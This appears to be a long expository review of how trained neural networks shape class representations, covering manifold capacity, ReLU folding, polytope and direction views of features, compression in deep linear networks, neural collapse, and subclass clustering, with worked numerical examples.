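Their main measure is manifold capacity, where "manifold" means a class cluster. In a layer with N neurons and P classes, each class is randomly labeled plus or minus, and the test is whether one hyperplane can separate all the plus classes from all the minus classes. When N and P are large, such a hyperplane almost always exists until P/N reaches a critical value α, above which it almost never does. This value is the capacity, the number of classes per neuron that a hyperplane can separate under random labels. With a capacity of 0.1, a hyperplane can separate about 100 classes in a layer of 1,000 neurons.

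The capacity reaches its maximum, 2, when every class has shrunk to a single point. It is lowest when each class consists of M unrelated points. Splitting P such classes is as hard as splitting M·P separate points, which works up to M·P = 2N, so the capacity P/N is 2/M. With 100 photographs per class, the capacity lies between 0.02 and 2.

The capacity depends on the radius and dimension of the classes and on the correlation of their means. Cohen and colleagues define radius and dimension using "anchor points". The vector w of the separating hyperplane is a weighted sum of these points, at most one from each class. Each anchor point lies in the convex hull of its class cluster, the smallest convex shape that contains the cluster. A class's anchor point changes with the labels and with the positions of the other classes. The radius R is the root-mean-square distance of these anchor points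 from the class mean, divided by the length of that mean. The dimension D measures how many directions they spread over, and for a round ball it equals the ball's ordinary dimension. The centre correlation is the average absolute cosine between class means. A high value lowers the capacity, because random labels often put neighbouring classes on opposite sides of the hyperplane.

Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give a short formula for large clusters of many dimensions whose means are uncorrelated:

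α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

Smaller or flatter classes thus leave room for more of them.

### From the pixels to the last layer

Cohen and colleagues took 50 classes at a time and, in one version of the experiment, used only the 10% of images in each class that AlexNet classified most confidently. Between the pixels and the last layer before the readout, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. Putting 80 and 1.4 into the formula gives a capacity of 0.019, and 20 and 0.8 give 0.128, nearly seven times as much. The lower dimension alone would give 0.076, and the smaller radius alone only 0.032. Using the measured values at each layer, they likewise found that the change in dimension alone yielded 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones.

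The pixel layer's dimension and radius provide little information about the classes. For M random points, the theory predicts a dimension of about 0.73M and a radius of 1.46, so about 110 unrelated points would give roughly the same values. More photographs would raise the pixel layer's dimension, so the size of the fall from 80 depends partly on how many photographs the analyst uses.

Two controls show that most of the improvement in capacity and geometry comes from training, not from the architecture or the number of photographs. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the photographs among the classes, radius and dimension stayed near their pixel-layer values throughout the trained network. When they kept the true classes but gave AlexNet random weights, capacity and geometry barely improved, and the correlations between class centres did not fall.

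### One operation at a time

Measuring each operation separately gave a less orderly picture. The table combines the results for AlexNet and VGG-16.

| Operation | Radius | Dimension | Centre correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | usually falls | rises | usually falls |
| Max pooling alone | falls | falls | usually rises |
| Convolution or fully connected step alone | no clear pattern | no clear pattern | no clear pattern |
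| Convolution and ReLU, once or more, then pooling | tends to fall | tends to fall | falls |
| Fully connected step, then ReLU | falls | falls | may rise |

A linear step can help a later ReLU separate classes, even when the linear step alone raises the correlation between them. Suppose two very tight classes have means (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.6. An affine step that subtracts 2 from each coordinate moves the means to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which raises the absolute cosine to 1. ReLU then maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lowers it to 0. Without the affine step, ReLU would have left the means unchanged, because all their coordinates are positive.

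The example also shows how a trained layer can avoid the effect described for random layers, where ReLU pulls directions at an acute angle closer together. The learned constants can shift what two classes have in common below the threshold, so that ReLU removes it. With random weights and no such shift, the same sequence of operations gives no reliable improvement.

### Why an invertible map can change the capacity

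An invertible linear map cannot change whether a hyperplane can separate two sets of points. But the capacity Cohen and colleagues measure can change under such a map, because their procedure doesn't use the whole layer.

They draw 4,096 neurons at random from each layer. To measure the capacity numerically, they project the activation vectors at random into n dimensions, assign random labels to the classes and test whether a hyperplane separates the classes by label. They repeat this with many labellings to find the n at which half of the labellings are separable. The capacity is P divided by this n. Choosing n neurons instead of projecting gives very similar results, except in layers where very few neurons respond to any one input.

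When an invertible map A is applied before the random projection G, the test uses GAx instead of Gx. G weights all directions equally, but GA gives more weight to the directions that A stretches. The test needs a smaller n if those directions distinguish the classes, and a larger n if they carry mostly variation within classes.

The two streaks from the first section show this effect. If we project them onto random lines, their centres are at least six standard deviations apart for only 4% of the lines. After we apply the map diag(0.1, 4), they are that far apart for 77%.

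The values from the theory are also based on sampled neurons, and the radius uses ordinary distances, which an invertible map can change. Before computing the radius, Cohen and colleagues also project out directions that the class means share, which adds a linear step of their own.

A higher capacity after a linear step therefore means that the classes are easier to separate using a small random sample of the layer. This may matter in practice, for instance to a later neuron with few inputs, but it doesn't mean that the whole layer separates more classes than before. Convolutions aren't always invertible, and one that loses information can also make separable classes inseparable.

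### The linear map places, ReLU folds

In the first section's example of the folded interval, the affine map placed the data and ReLU folded them. In more dimensions, as Keup and Helias explain, each neuron's threshold is a hyperplane, and ReLU flattens everything on the negative side onto it. This merges points and loses information if the data fill all the dimensions of the layer. But if the layer has more dimensions than the data, the hyperplane can cut through the data at a slant, and ReLU then bends them into an unused dimension without merging any points.

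The bend lets the next flat boundary separate points in the interior of the data from those around them. In one example, a ring-shaped outer class surrounds an inner class in the plane. Three ReLU neurons fold the plane into three dimensions, where one hyperplane puts all of the inner class and 96.8% of the outer class on the correct sides. A network restricted to two neurons per layer can't fold the data this way and has to separate the ring piece by piece, which took seven layers. Folding is also consistent with the rise in dimension that Cohen and colleagues found after ReLU, since bending a straight line makes it span two dimensions instead of one.

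Keup and Helias used this account to predict how a neuron's values should be distributed within each class. A useful fold runs through the inner class, so members of that class lie near the neuron's threshold and members of the outer class lie on both sides of it. For each neuron and class, they plotted a tuning curve, a histogram of the neuron's values just before ReLU. The curve of an outer class should therefore have two peaks with a dip near zero.

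They trained ten networks to recognise poker hands from the suit and rank of five cards, a task on which a linear classifier scores close to chance. Each network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Before training, the tuning curves were close to Gaussian. Afterwards, many had two or more peaks. Hartigan's dip statistic, which measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak, also tended to be larger. Silencing ten neurons with large dip statistics reduced accuracy considerably, while silencing ten with small ones had little effect.

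The silencing test is the strongest part of this evidence because it links the peaks to the network's performance. But the cards' discrete values can also create peaks, and Keup and Helias acknowledge that this makes the curves harder to interpret. They had expected the angle between a neuron's hyperplane and the data to distinguish the neurons with large dips, but it did not. Two peaks also don't show that a class has two variants, because a ring like the one in the egg example has two peaks when projected onto a line.

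Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, tried to measure folding directly. They move along a straight line between two inputs and record which neurons are on at each point. They count it as folding if this pattern becomes more similar to the starting pattern again along the way. In networks with 60 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits, folding increased with depth, with a correlation of 0.987 for the random seed that gave the best networks. Widening a two-layer network from 30 to 300 neurons per layer raised the share of paths with folding from 35% to 97%.

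This measure captures only part of what Keup and Helias mean by folding. It is always zero for a network with one hidden layer, because a straight line crosses each of that layer's hyperplanes at most once, so the pattern can never return towards its start. Yet one layer is enough to fold the egg. *The Space Between* (2025) extends the measure to activation functions other than ReLU and adds a training penalty for low folding.

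### Regions or directions as units of meaning

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the regions between neurons' thresholds might be the natural units for describing what a network represents. The thresholds of all later neurons divide a layer's feature space into polytopes, regions with flat sides. Each polytope has its own fixed pattern of neurons that are on and off, so within it the rest of the network acts as a single affine map. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses this fact to give exact explanations of a network's output within each region.

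The usual alternative treats a concept as a direction, with the length of the vector along it giving the concept's strength. Black and colleagues point out that this can fail in a nonlinear network. When they scaled up the activation vector of a cougar photograph, its direction stayed the same, but the network changed its answer to cheetah. They suggested that groups of neighbouring polytopes have a single meaning even where a direction has several, and tested three predictions:

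- Small regions should have one meaning. Most clusters of activation vectors in an image network and in the language model GPT-2 small did, and clustering the on/off patterns also gave meaningful groups. But directions that they extracted with a standard factorisation method mostly had one meaning too.
- Thresholds should be denser between images of different classes than between images of one class. This was true in the trained network, increasingly so towards the output, and not in an untrained one. The difference was small.
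- The predicted class should change where a scaled vector crosses many thresholds. The evidence supported this only in part: thresholds were densest about halfway between the vector and the origin, while many class changes occurred far out, where there were few.

The second test depends on the choice of coordinates. Black and colleagues divided the number of neurons that differ between two points by the Euclidean distance between the points. An invertible map, with the next weights adjusted to compensate, would change the distance but not the number, so part of a small difference could come from how they measured distance. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, avoided this problem by counting the switches along straight input segments between data points, which doesn't require a distance in feature space. In a breast cancer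 data set, the count fell during training on segments within a class and rose on segments between classes. The data set is small, but the result supports the idea that training moves thresholds to the gaps between classes.

Defenders of the view that features are directions reply that it does not assume a linear network. A network needs nonlinear steps to compute new features, because a linear function only rearranges existing directions, but it can still represent those features as directions. They add that even untrained ReLU networks have polytopes, so the existence of polytopes is not evidence that they are meaningful. Transformers also rescale their vectors before each layer, which preserves directions but could move a vector into another polytope. This cannot happen if all thresholds pass through the origin, because every polytope is then a cone and a rescaled vector stays inside it.

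The reply is right that nonlinear computation is compatible with linear representation. Saurez and colleagues go further and argue that the fixed matrices that carry information between a transformer's parts require directions with a stable meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that networks could use highly nonlinear representations but tend to behave in a strikingly linear way. Still, the reply doesn't establish how far along a direction its meaning remains valid, which was the problem with the cougar.

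In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for on/off patterns. They reduced each activation in the last hidden layer of an image classifier to its sign, then assigned each test image to the most common class among the training images with the most similar signs. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, this method's error rate was within three percentage points of the full network's.

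This success is not by itself evidence for regions over directions. A neuron with a randomly oriented hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so the share of many such neurons whose signs differ estimates the angle. Trained hyperplanes are not random, but a classifier that compares signs may still be approximately comparing directions.

Göring and colleagues also flipped 20% of the signs in every hidden layer, which reduced accuracy to chance. When they instead kept the signs and replaced every magnitude with a random number, ResNet-18, an image network with connections that skip layers, still had an accuracy of 93–95%. In the same test, fully connected networks lost 32 to 36 percentage points with ReLU and two similar functions, but only about 2 with tanh. The comparison is deliberately unequal. Flipped signs also damage later layers, whereas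 in the magnitude test the experimenters restored the correct signs at every layer. The intact network had used the true magnitudes to compute those signs. The signs evidently carry most of the information about the class, but the network may still need magnitudes to produce them.

Even so, individual polytopes are too small to serve as concepts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that 220,738 inputs to a small transformer produced 67,313 different on/off patterns in its first layer and 145,834 in its second, an average of about 3.3 and 1.5 inputs per pattern. Black and colleagues worked with groups of polytopes for this reason, but such groups depend on the choice of clustering method and distance measure.

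In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express each activation vector through a large set of neurons, few of which are active at once. They argue that determining which inputs belong to a concept requires a threshold as well as a direction. A single ReLU neuron provides both, but it selects everything on one side of a hyperplane, which is often too much. They therefore propose a unit of intermediate size, a few chosen neurons that must be active together while the rest are ignored, which selects a smaller convex region.

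For a finite set of examples, a combination of neurons can isolate a concept if and only if no other example lies in the concept's convex hull. An invertible linear map sends convex hulls to convex hulls, so this condition, unlike a radius or a cosine, doesn't depend on the coordinates. For a concept surrounded by others in a plane, combining seven neurons instead of using one raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly included examples, from 0.405 to 0.887. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, combining five neurons raised it from 0.446 to 0.768.

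Single neurons did better in autoencoders that keep only the most active neurons for each input. Across both designs, the best score for 12 of 15 concepts came from a single neuron in this kind of autoencoder. Whether a neuron is kept depends on how active the others are, which gives it extra boundaries, so even a concept that one neuron appears to encode may depend on the thresholds of many others.

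## Stacks of trained linear layers: classes tighten and spread apart

Cohen and colleagues found no clear pattern in what a single trained linear step does to class clusters, but a pattern does appear when many such steps follow one another. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear steps such as ReLU in between. A single matrix could compute anything such a network can, but the network's intermediate layers show what training makes linear maps do to classes.

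### The compression theorem

The network has L weight matrices and sorts N examples into K classes of n examples each. Each class's label is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that class's position and 0 elsewhere. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's K outputs and this vector.

Wang and colleagues assume that the examples are nearly orthonormal. Each example's squared length is within θ/N of 1, and the inner product of any two is within θ/N of 0, where θ is below 1/4. There must also be at least as many input dimensions as examples. They assume three things about the trained weights:

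- The product of all the matrices reproduces every label exactly and has the smallest sum of squared entries among the matrices that do.
- The matrices are balanced. They share the same stretch factors (singular values), and the directions that one matrix stretches most line up with those that the next one stretches most. The last matrix may deviate slightly, by an amount δ.
- In every matrix but the last, K singular values are large and nearly all the others are close to a small number ε.

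They prove that gradient descent produces such weights in a restricted case. They assume that the examples are exactly orthonormal, that there are as many examples as dimensions, and that each initial matrix is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a small number ξ. They also assume that the training steps are infinitely small and that training reaches a perfect fit. The properties held approximately in networks they trained on nearly orthonormal data.

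They compute two measures at each layer l. The compression measure C_l = tr(S_W)/tr(S_B) is the reciprocal of the plain trace ratio from the first section, so a smaller value means tighter classes. The discrimination measure D_l is 1 minus the largest cosine between any two class means. It is 0 if two means point the same way and 1 if the closest pair is at right angles. Both measures can change under an invertible map.

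When n is large, the theorem shows that each layer multiplies C by a factor of about

ε²/n^(1/L),

with explicit bounds above and below. For the class means it gives

D_l ≥ 1 − 32(θ + 4δ)(2 − (l + 1)/L),

minus a term that vanishes as n grows. The right-hand side rises by the same amount at every layer, and in this sense the separation of the class means grows linearly with depth.

The result for D is much weaker than the one for C. It is only a lower bound, so D need not grow linearly. If θ + 4δ is 1/32 or more, the bound is never above zero, which is uninformative because D cannot be negative. The data assumption also leaves little room for the means to spread, since with ten classes it already keeps the cosine between any two input class means below 0.03.

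The experiments provide some of the missing support. In six-layer linear networks trained on 30 artificial examples in three classes, C stayed between its theoretical bounds and D rose linearly. With the default initial weights of the software library PyTorch, C still fell at a roughly constant rate. The evidence for D with these weights is unclear because the paper's text reports approximately linear growth, but a figure caption describes the pattern as disappearing.

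### Why the ratio shrinks at a constant rate

When the examples are exactly orthonormal, the product of all the matrices has K nonzero singular values, each equal to √n. If the matrices are balanced, each contributes almost equally to this stretching, so each has K singular values of about n^(1/(2L)). The differences between class means lie in these K directions, so each layer multiplies the squared distance between class means by about n^(1/L).

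The network gives all members of a class the same output, so the product of the matrices must send the differences between them to zero. These differences therefore lie outside the strong directions. Each layer before the last multiplies them by about ε, and their squared length by about ε². The last matrix removes what remains. Dividing ε² by n^(1/L) gives the factor in the theorem.

With ten examples per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, the factor is about 0.06, so the ratio falls roughly sixteenfold per layer. In the restricted case that Wang and colleagues prove, ε equals ξ, the scale of the initial weights. Training enlarges K directions and leaves nearly all the others at their original size. Halving ξ would therefore make the factor four times smaller, so how fast classes tighten depends partly on how the network is initialised.

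### A three-layer example

Two classes of points in a plane show both effects. Every point in one class has x = 1, and every point in the other has x = −1. In both classes, y has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Each of three layers applies diag(1, 0.1), which leaves x unchanged and divides y by 10.

| Layers applied | Class means | Angle between the means | C (within-class / between-class scatter) |
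|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) and (−1, 2) | 53° | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2) | 157° | 0.01 |
| 2 | (1, 0.02) and (−1, 0.02) | 178° | 0.0001 |
| 3 | (1, 0.002) and (−1, 0.002) | 179.8° | 0.000001 |

The ratio C falls by a factor of 100 at each layer. The angle between the means grows mostly in the first layer. After that, the means are almost opposite each other, so the angle can't grow much more.

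The rate is constant only if all members of a class have exactly the same x. If x also varied within each class, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio would fall from 1.01 to 0.02 and then level off at 0.01. The layers cannot shrink the variation in x without also moving the class means closer together. The theorem's assumption that the network reproduces every label exactly rules out this variation.

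### Compactness without new separability

The line x = 0 separates the two classes perfectly at every stage of the example, including before the first layer. No linear map can make classes linearly separable if they weren't already. The layers make these already separable classes compact.

The theorem's data assumption guarantees this separability. Nearly orthonormal examples are linearly independent, so a linear classifier can reproduce any labels, even random ones. The assumption doesn't involve the labels, so the theorem would also apply to examples divided at random into equal "classes". A trained linear stack can therefore tighten groups whose members have nothing in common, and tight clusters of training examples are not evidence that a class is natural.

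The amount of tightening also depends on the measure. Many studies use tr(S_W S_B†), where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. Wang and colleagues describe C as a simplification of this quantity, but the two can disagree completely. The pseudo-inverse version counts within-class scatter only along directions in which the class means differ. In the three-layer example it is zero from the start, because all the scatter is in y and the means differ only in x. It is also zero at the input for exactly orthonormal data, so in both cases the layers would have nothing to compress by this measure.

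### Linear layers in place of nonlinear ones

Real data are rarely separable at the input, so a network needs some nonlinear layers first. Wang and colleagues tested whether the remaining layers could be linear. They trained two eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLU throughout and the other with three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones.

At each layer they trained a linear probe and recorded its accuracy on the training images. They also computed a numerical rank, the number of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum, to measure how many directions the activation vectors occupy. In both networks, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and barely rose after that, while the rank rose and then fell. C decreased and D increased with depth in both, more smoothly in the network with linear layers. The pattern was similar on a set of film reviews, and C also fell and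 D rose in a pretrained VGG-11 on ImageNet.

This supports the view that early nonlinear layers make the classes separable and later layers make them compact. It does not show that ReLU is unnecessary in later layers generally. The probes' accuracy was measured on training images, which a network can separate without learning anything that holds for new ones.

Wang and colleagues did measure test accuracy. They started with two ReLU layers and added either more ReLU layers or linear ones, up to a total of nine layers. Both kinds of added layer improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a set of clothing images. A single matrix could replace all the added linear layers without changing the output, so they cannot have enlarged the set of functions the network can represent. They must have changed which of these functions the network learns.

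Compactness is a disadvantage when another task depends on differences within a class. Wang and colleagues also pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with one to five extra layers before the readout, then discarded the extra layers. When they had used more extra layers, the remaining features were less compressed, apparently because the extra layers had done some of the compression. A linear classifier trained on those features was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.

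### Neural collapse

Training often continues long after a network classifies every training example correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last layer before the readout then approaches a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

- The activation vectors of each class gather at their class mean.
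- Once the overall mean has been subtracted, the class means have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles. They form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.
- The readout's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The number of classes, K, determines the angle. Centred vectors of equal length always have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1), so if all the angles are equal, each is 120° for 3 classes, about 96° for 10 and 90.6° for 100.

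That average is automatic, but the lengths also become nearly equal empirically, as do the cosines of the individual pairs. Papyan and colleagues measured this and found that the standard deviation of the cosines fell towards zero during training.

Their experiments covered seven image data sets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and three types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). They used the same number of training images for every class. They trained each network for 300 or 350 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. For each combination of data set and network type, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the model with the lowest test error, training 480 models in all. The collapse continued well after training accuracy had reached 99.9% (99.6% on ImageNet).

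They also argued that collapse improves accuracy on new images. Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations between the first point of zero training error and the end of training, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and accuracy fell in two of the three ImageNet networks. Collapse progressed as training continued, so this comparison can't separate the effect of collapse from that of further training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse on training images but did not find it on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

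### When collapse occurs

Most theoretical explanations treat the last layer's activation vectors as free variables, as if the earlier layers could place every example anywhere, but Wang and colleagues do not. Their theorem implies that a deep enough linear network ends with tight classes and nearly perpendicular class means. Subtracting the overall mean turns perpendicular means of equal length into a simplex.

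*CÆNL* (2026) summarises other results for more realistic models. Certain ResNets and transformers with penalties on large weights come closer to collapse as they get deeper, but in some deep models an arrangement with fewer dimensions has a lower loss than the simplex. A collapsed model can also have poor accuracy on new data when the signal that distinguishes the classes is weak.

**The optimiser.** In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report more than 3,900 training runs. They compared SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Both Adam and AdamW can use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before adapting the step, whereas AdamW applies it separately. A ResNet trained on clothing images gave the following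 final values, where lower means closer to collapse.

| Optimiser | Within-class scatter | Departure from a simplex | Mismatch between readout weights and class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Even with AdamW, within-class scatter fell by 97% from its initial value, so the classes became tight, but their means remained further from a simplex.

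Such measures level off above zero in any finite training run, so no obvious threshold marks a complete collapse. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a simpler test, which checks whether the readout weights sum to zero over the classes. If the weights align with a simplex, they must sum to zero because the vectors of a simplex do.

Under SGD with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradients for the readout weights sum to zero over the classes, so only weight decay changes the sum of the weights, shrinking it exponentially. Optimisers like Adam rescale each gradient entry, so the gradients no longer sum to zero. In the extreme case where only the signs are kept, the entries −0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which sum to zero, become −1, +1 and +1, which sum to 1. For a simplified optimiser that uses only signs, Zhao and colleagues prove that the measure based on the sum of the readout weights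 stays above zero if weight decay is applied separately from the gradient. The measure eventually vanishes if the decay is part of the gradient and the learning rate falls to zero.

They also found that two runs differing only in momentum (how much past updates carry over into the next) reached almost the same training loss but clearly different values on the collapse measures. A network's training loss therefore does not determine the angles between its classes.

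*The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) uses the free-variable model with a squared-error loss and proves that the members of a class collapse to one point whatever vectors serve as labels. The arrangement of the class means is less robust to the choice of labels.

With one-hot labels, the angles between the uncentred class means depend on the penalty on the readout's bias, the constant that the readout adds to its scores. If the penalty is small, the class means form a simplex around the origin even before centring. As the penalty grows, the angles between them shrink towards 90°. For three classes, the uncentred angle can therefore be anywhere from 120° down to almost 90° for the same data and labels. Subtracting the overall mean gives 120° in every case.

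Rotating all the label vectors leaves the optimal class means unchanged but rotates the readout weights, so the two no longer align. It is still unknown which label encodings lead to a simplex. Massion and colleagues conjecture that, for balanced classes, the labels must form a simplex too, possibly shifted from the origin.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained networks to add two numbers modulo 97, so that sums wrap around from 96 to 0. Each of the 97 possible answers is a class. The trained readout weights lay around a circle in two dimensions, with neighbouring classes 3.7° apart, whereas neural collapse predicts a simplex in 96 dimensions, with every pair of classes 90.6° apart. The learned vectors for the input numbers also lay on a circle.

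This arrangement reflects the task, because adding 1 to an input always rotates the answer by the same angle. But neighbours on the circle need not be consecutive numbers. A network may place each number 5 steps from the one before, which puts 1 and 2 about 19° apart. The circular order can be interpreted only if one knows the step size the network has learned.

Tan and colleagues explain the circle as a trade-off between cross-entropy loss and weight decay. In their worked example, the simplex lowers the loss by about 0.24 compared with the circle. When the readout is a product of two matrices, weight decay penalises the sum of its singular values, which is 96.5 for the simplex and 13.9 for the circle. A penalty coefficient above about 0.003 therefore favours the circle.

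This calculation is less decisive than it looks, partly because its result depends on the length of the features. At the scale used in the example, both arrangements give the correct class a probability of only 2–3%. With features ten times longer, the simplex gives it 99.6% and the circle 8%, and both the difference in loss and the penalty needed to favour the circle are about ten times larger. The calculation also doesn't use the fact that the task is addition, so it would favour a circle equally for 97 unrelated kinds of object. A separate part of the argument uses the task's structure to show that the sum of two input vectors can point to the correct answer when the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle.

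### Equal angles without equal similarity

For ordinary classifiers, the equal angles have a simpler source, which is that one-hot labels treat all classes alike. Swapping the names of two classes doesn't change the form of the loss. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) shows that this symmetry singles out a simplex before any training.

Suppose a network gives three scores that sum to zero and form a vector of fixed length. For an input of class 1, cross-entropy is lowest when the scores are proportional to (2, −1, −1), because an uneven split between the two wrong classes would raise the loss. The best directions for classes 2 and 3 are (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and all three directions are 120° apart. The calculation doesn't use the inputs, so the angles are the same for cats, dogs and trucks as for three breeds of dog.

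These angles are between score vectors, and the features that produce the scores can have different angles. Beggas gives an example in which stretching the features in one direction and shrinking them in another, with the opposite change to the readout weights, leaves every score the same. With factors of 2 and 1/2, the angles between the three feature vectors change from 120° each to about 164°, 98° and 98°. Of all the ways to produce these scores, the equal-angle version with matching readout weights has the smallest sum of squared features and weights. A penalty on this sum can therefore select equal angles even though the scores alone don't require them.

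Equal angles between class means can thus result from the training objective, in which case they provide no information about how similar the classes are. Papyan and colleagues note that a fully collapsed network has no tendency to confuse some pairs of classes more than others. In a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network, the mean for cats is 96° from the means for both dogs and trucks. Any information about similarity would have to come from small departures from the simplex, from earlier layers or from inputs outside the training set. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) constructs a training objective whose global minima all form a simplex.

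Networks with several readouts provide a test of this explanation. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained networks on a sequence of tasks, each with its own classes and readout. Classes in the same task, which the same loss compares, collapsed and had means at equal angles, but the angles and relative lengths of class means from different tasks varied.

The number of training examples in each class also affects how far apart the classes end up. When a single readout covers all the classes and those from earlier tasks are underrepresented, the earlier classes' activation vectors gather near the origin and their readout weights become constant vectors. Two classes with little in common can therefore end up close together if both are rare in the training data.

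## One concept that appears as several clusters

Training pulls a class's feature vectors toward their mean, but some differences within the class usually survive. If the vectors form several groups, the network may have learned several subtypes, or the groups may come from the distance measure. A change of coordinates can make such groups appear or disappear, as the example of the two streaks in the plane showed. With real activations, nobody knows the right grouping in advance, so telling these explanations apart takes further tests.

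### Difference vectors and word length

If a language model represents a relation as a fixed direction, going from "man" to "woman" should add the same vector as going from "king" to "queen", so the four words should form a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for such shapes in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

They began with the features of a sparse autoencoder, the type of auxiliary network that Zhang and colleagues studied. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results to get an approximation x̂. Training minimises a quantity such as

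‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (how many numbers are nonzero),

where λ sets the price of each active entry. The dictionary of learned directions usually has more entries than the feature space has dimensions. Researchers call the entries features and try to interpret each one as a concept.

Li and colleagues computed the differences between pairs of feature directions and grouped them with k-means, but found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activation vectors in early layers, using word pairs with known relations such as country and capital. The main direction of variation among these pairs' difference vectors corresponded to the difference in length between the two words' last tokens.

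To see the damage this can do, suppose one axis encodes "capital of", a second "adjective for", and a third the number of letters.

| Pair | Capital | Adjective | Change in letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria → Vienna | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Switzerland → Bern | 1 | 0 | −7 |
| Austria → Austrian | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Switzerland → Swiss | 0 | 1 | −6 |

The two capital vectors are 6 apart, while the two Swiss vectors are 1.7 apart, so k-means with two clusters groups the pairs by country. If we delete the letter axis, the two capital vectors become identical, and so do the two adjective vectors, so k-means groups the pairs by relation.

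Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to find the directions to delete. LDA finds directions where between-class scatter is large compared with within-class scatter, and each class here is a relation. Word length varies widely within each relation, so this ratio is low for it and the projection removes it. In their plots, the relations then form much tighter clusters, and countries and capitals come much closer to a parallelogram. They don't give a single before-and-after number for the improvement. Their silhouette scores indicate that this separation is easier in layer 12, a middle layer.

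Some of the tightening is automatic, because LDA uses the relation labels to find a projection that makes scatter within groups small relative to scatter between them. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and with fewer word pairs than that, a projection can usually collapse even randomly labelled groups to points. A convincing test would fit the projection on some pairs and measure the clusters on others. If the new pairs separate too, the relations were already linearly separable in the activations and word length was hiding them from k-means, since a projection cannot create separability. Calling length a "distractor" is the analyst's choice, because length might be the relevant direction for a question about spelling.

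### Subclasses inside an image class

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, describe how earlier researchers clustered the activations of a network trained on chest X-rays and found a large subgroup of images with chest drains within the class "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a network that only detects drains is useless for diagnosis.

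To study such subgroups, Nguyen and Kornblith combined ImageNet classes into 13, 17 or 26 superclasses of four subclasses each. They trained networks on the superclass labels alone, clustered the activation vectors within each superclass and compared the clusters with the subclasses. One of their scores, purity, is the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster.

In the last layer before the readout of a VGG-16, k-means reached a purity of 0.36 to 0.37 on the three data sets. Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the squared distances, reached 0.36 to 0.38. Single linkage, which merges clusters according to their two closest points, reached only 0.27. With four equally large subclasses, purity cannot fall below 0.25, and random groups score somewhat higher. K-means and Ward's method therefore detected the subclasses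 only weakly, and single linkage did not detect them.

When Nguyen and Kornblith assigned subclasses to superclasses at random, so that one label might cover a bird, a chair and a truck, the clusters matched the subclasses much better than they did with natural superclasses. This happened in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, especially near the output. They suggest that a network can recognise a natural superclass by features its members share, but has to learn separate features for each subclass in an arbitrary one. Random assignment also made the task harder, lowering superclass accuracy from 92.2% to 88.3% in ResNet-50 and from 86.3% to 76.5% in VGG-16.

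The loss mattered mainly in the last layers, where subclasses were less visible with squared error than with cross-entropy. Squared error also gave the worst clusters among nine losses and regularisation methods tested on other image collections. Ordinary cross-entropy was not the best for clustering, although earlier work had found it best for linear classifiers on new tasks.

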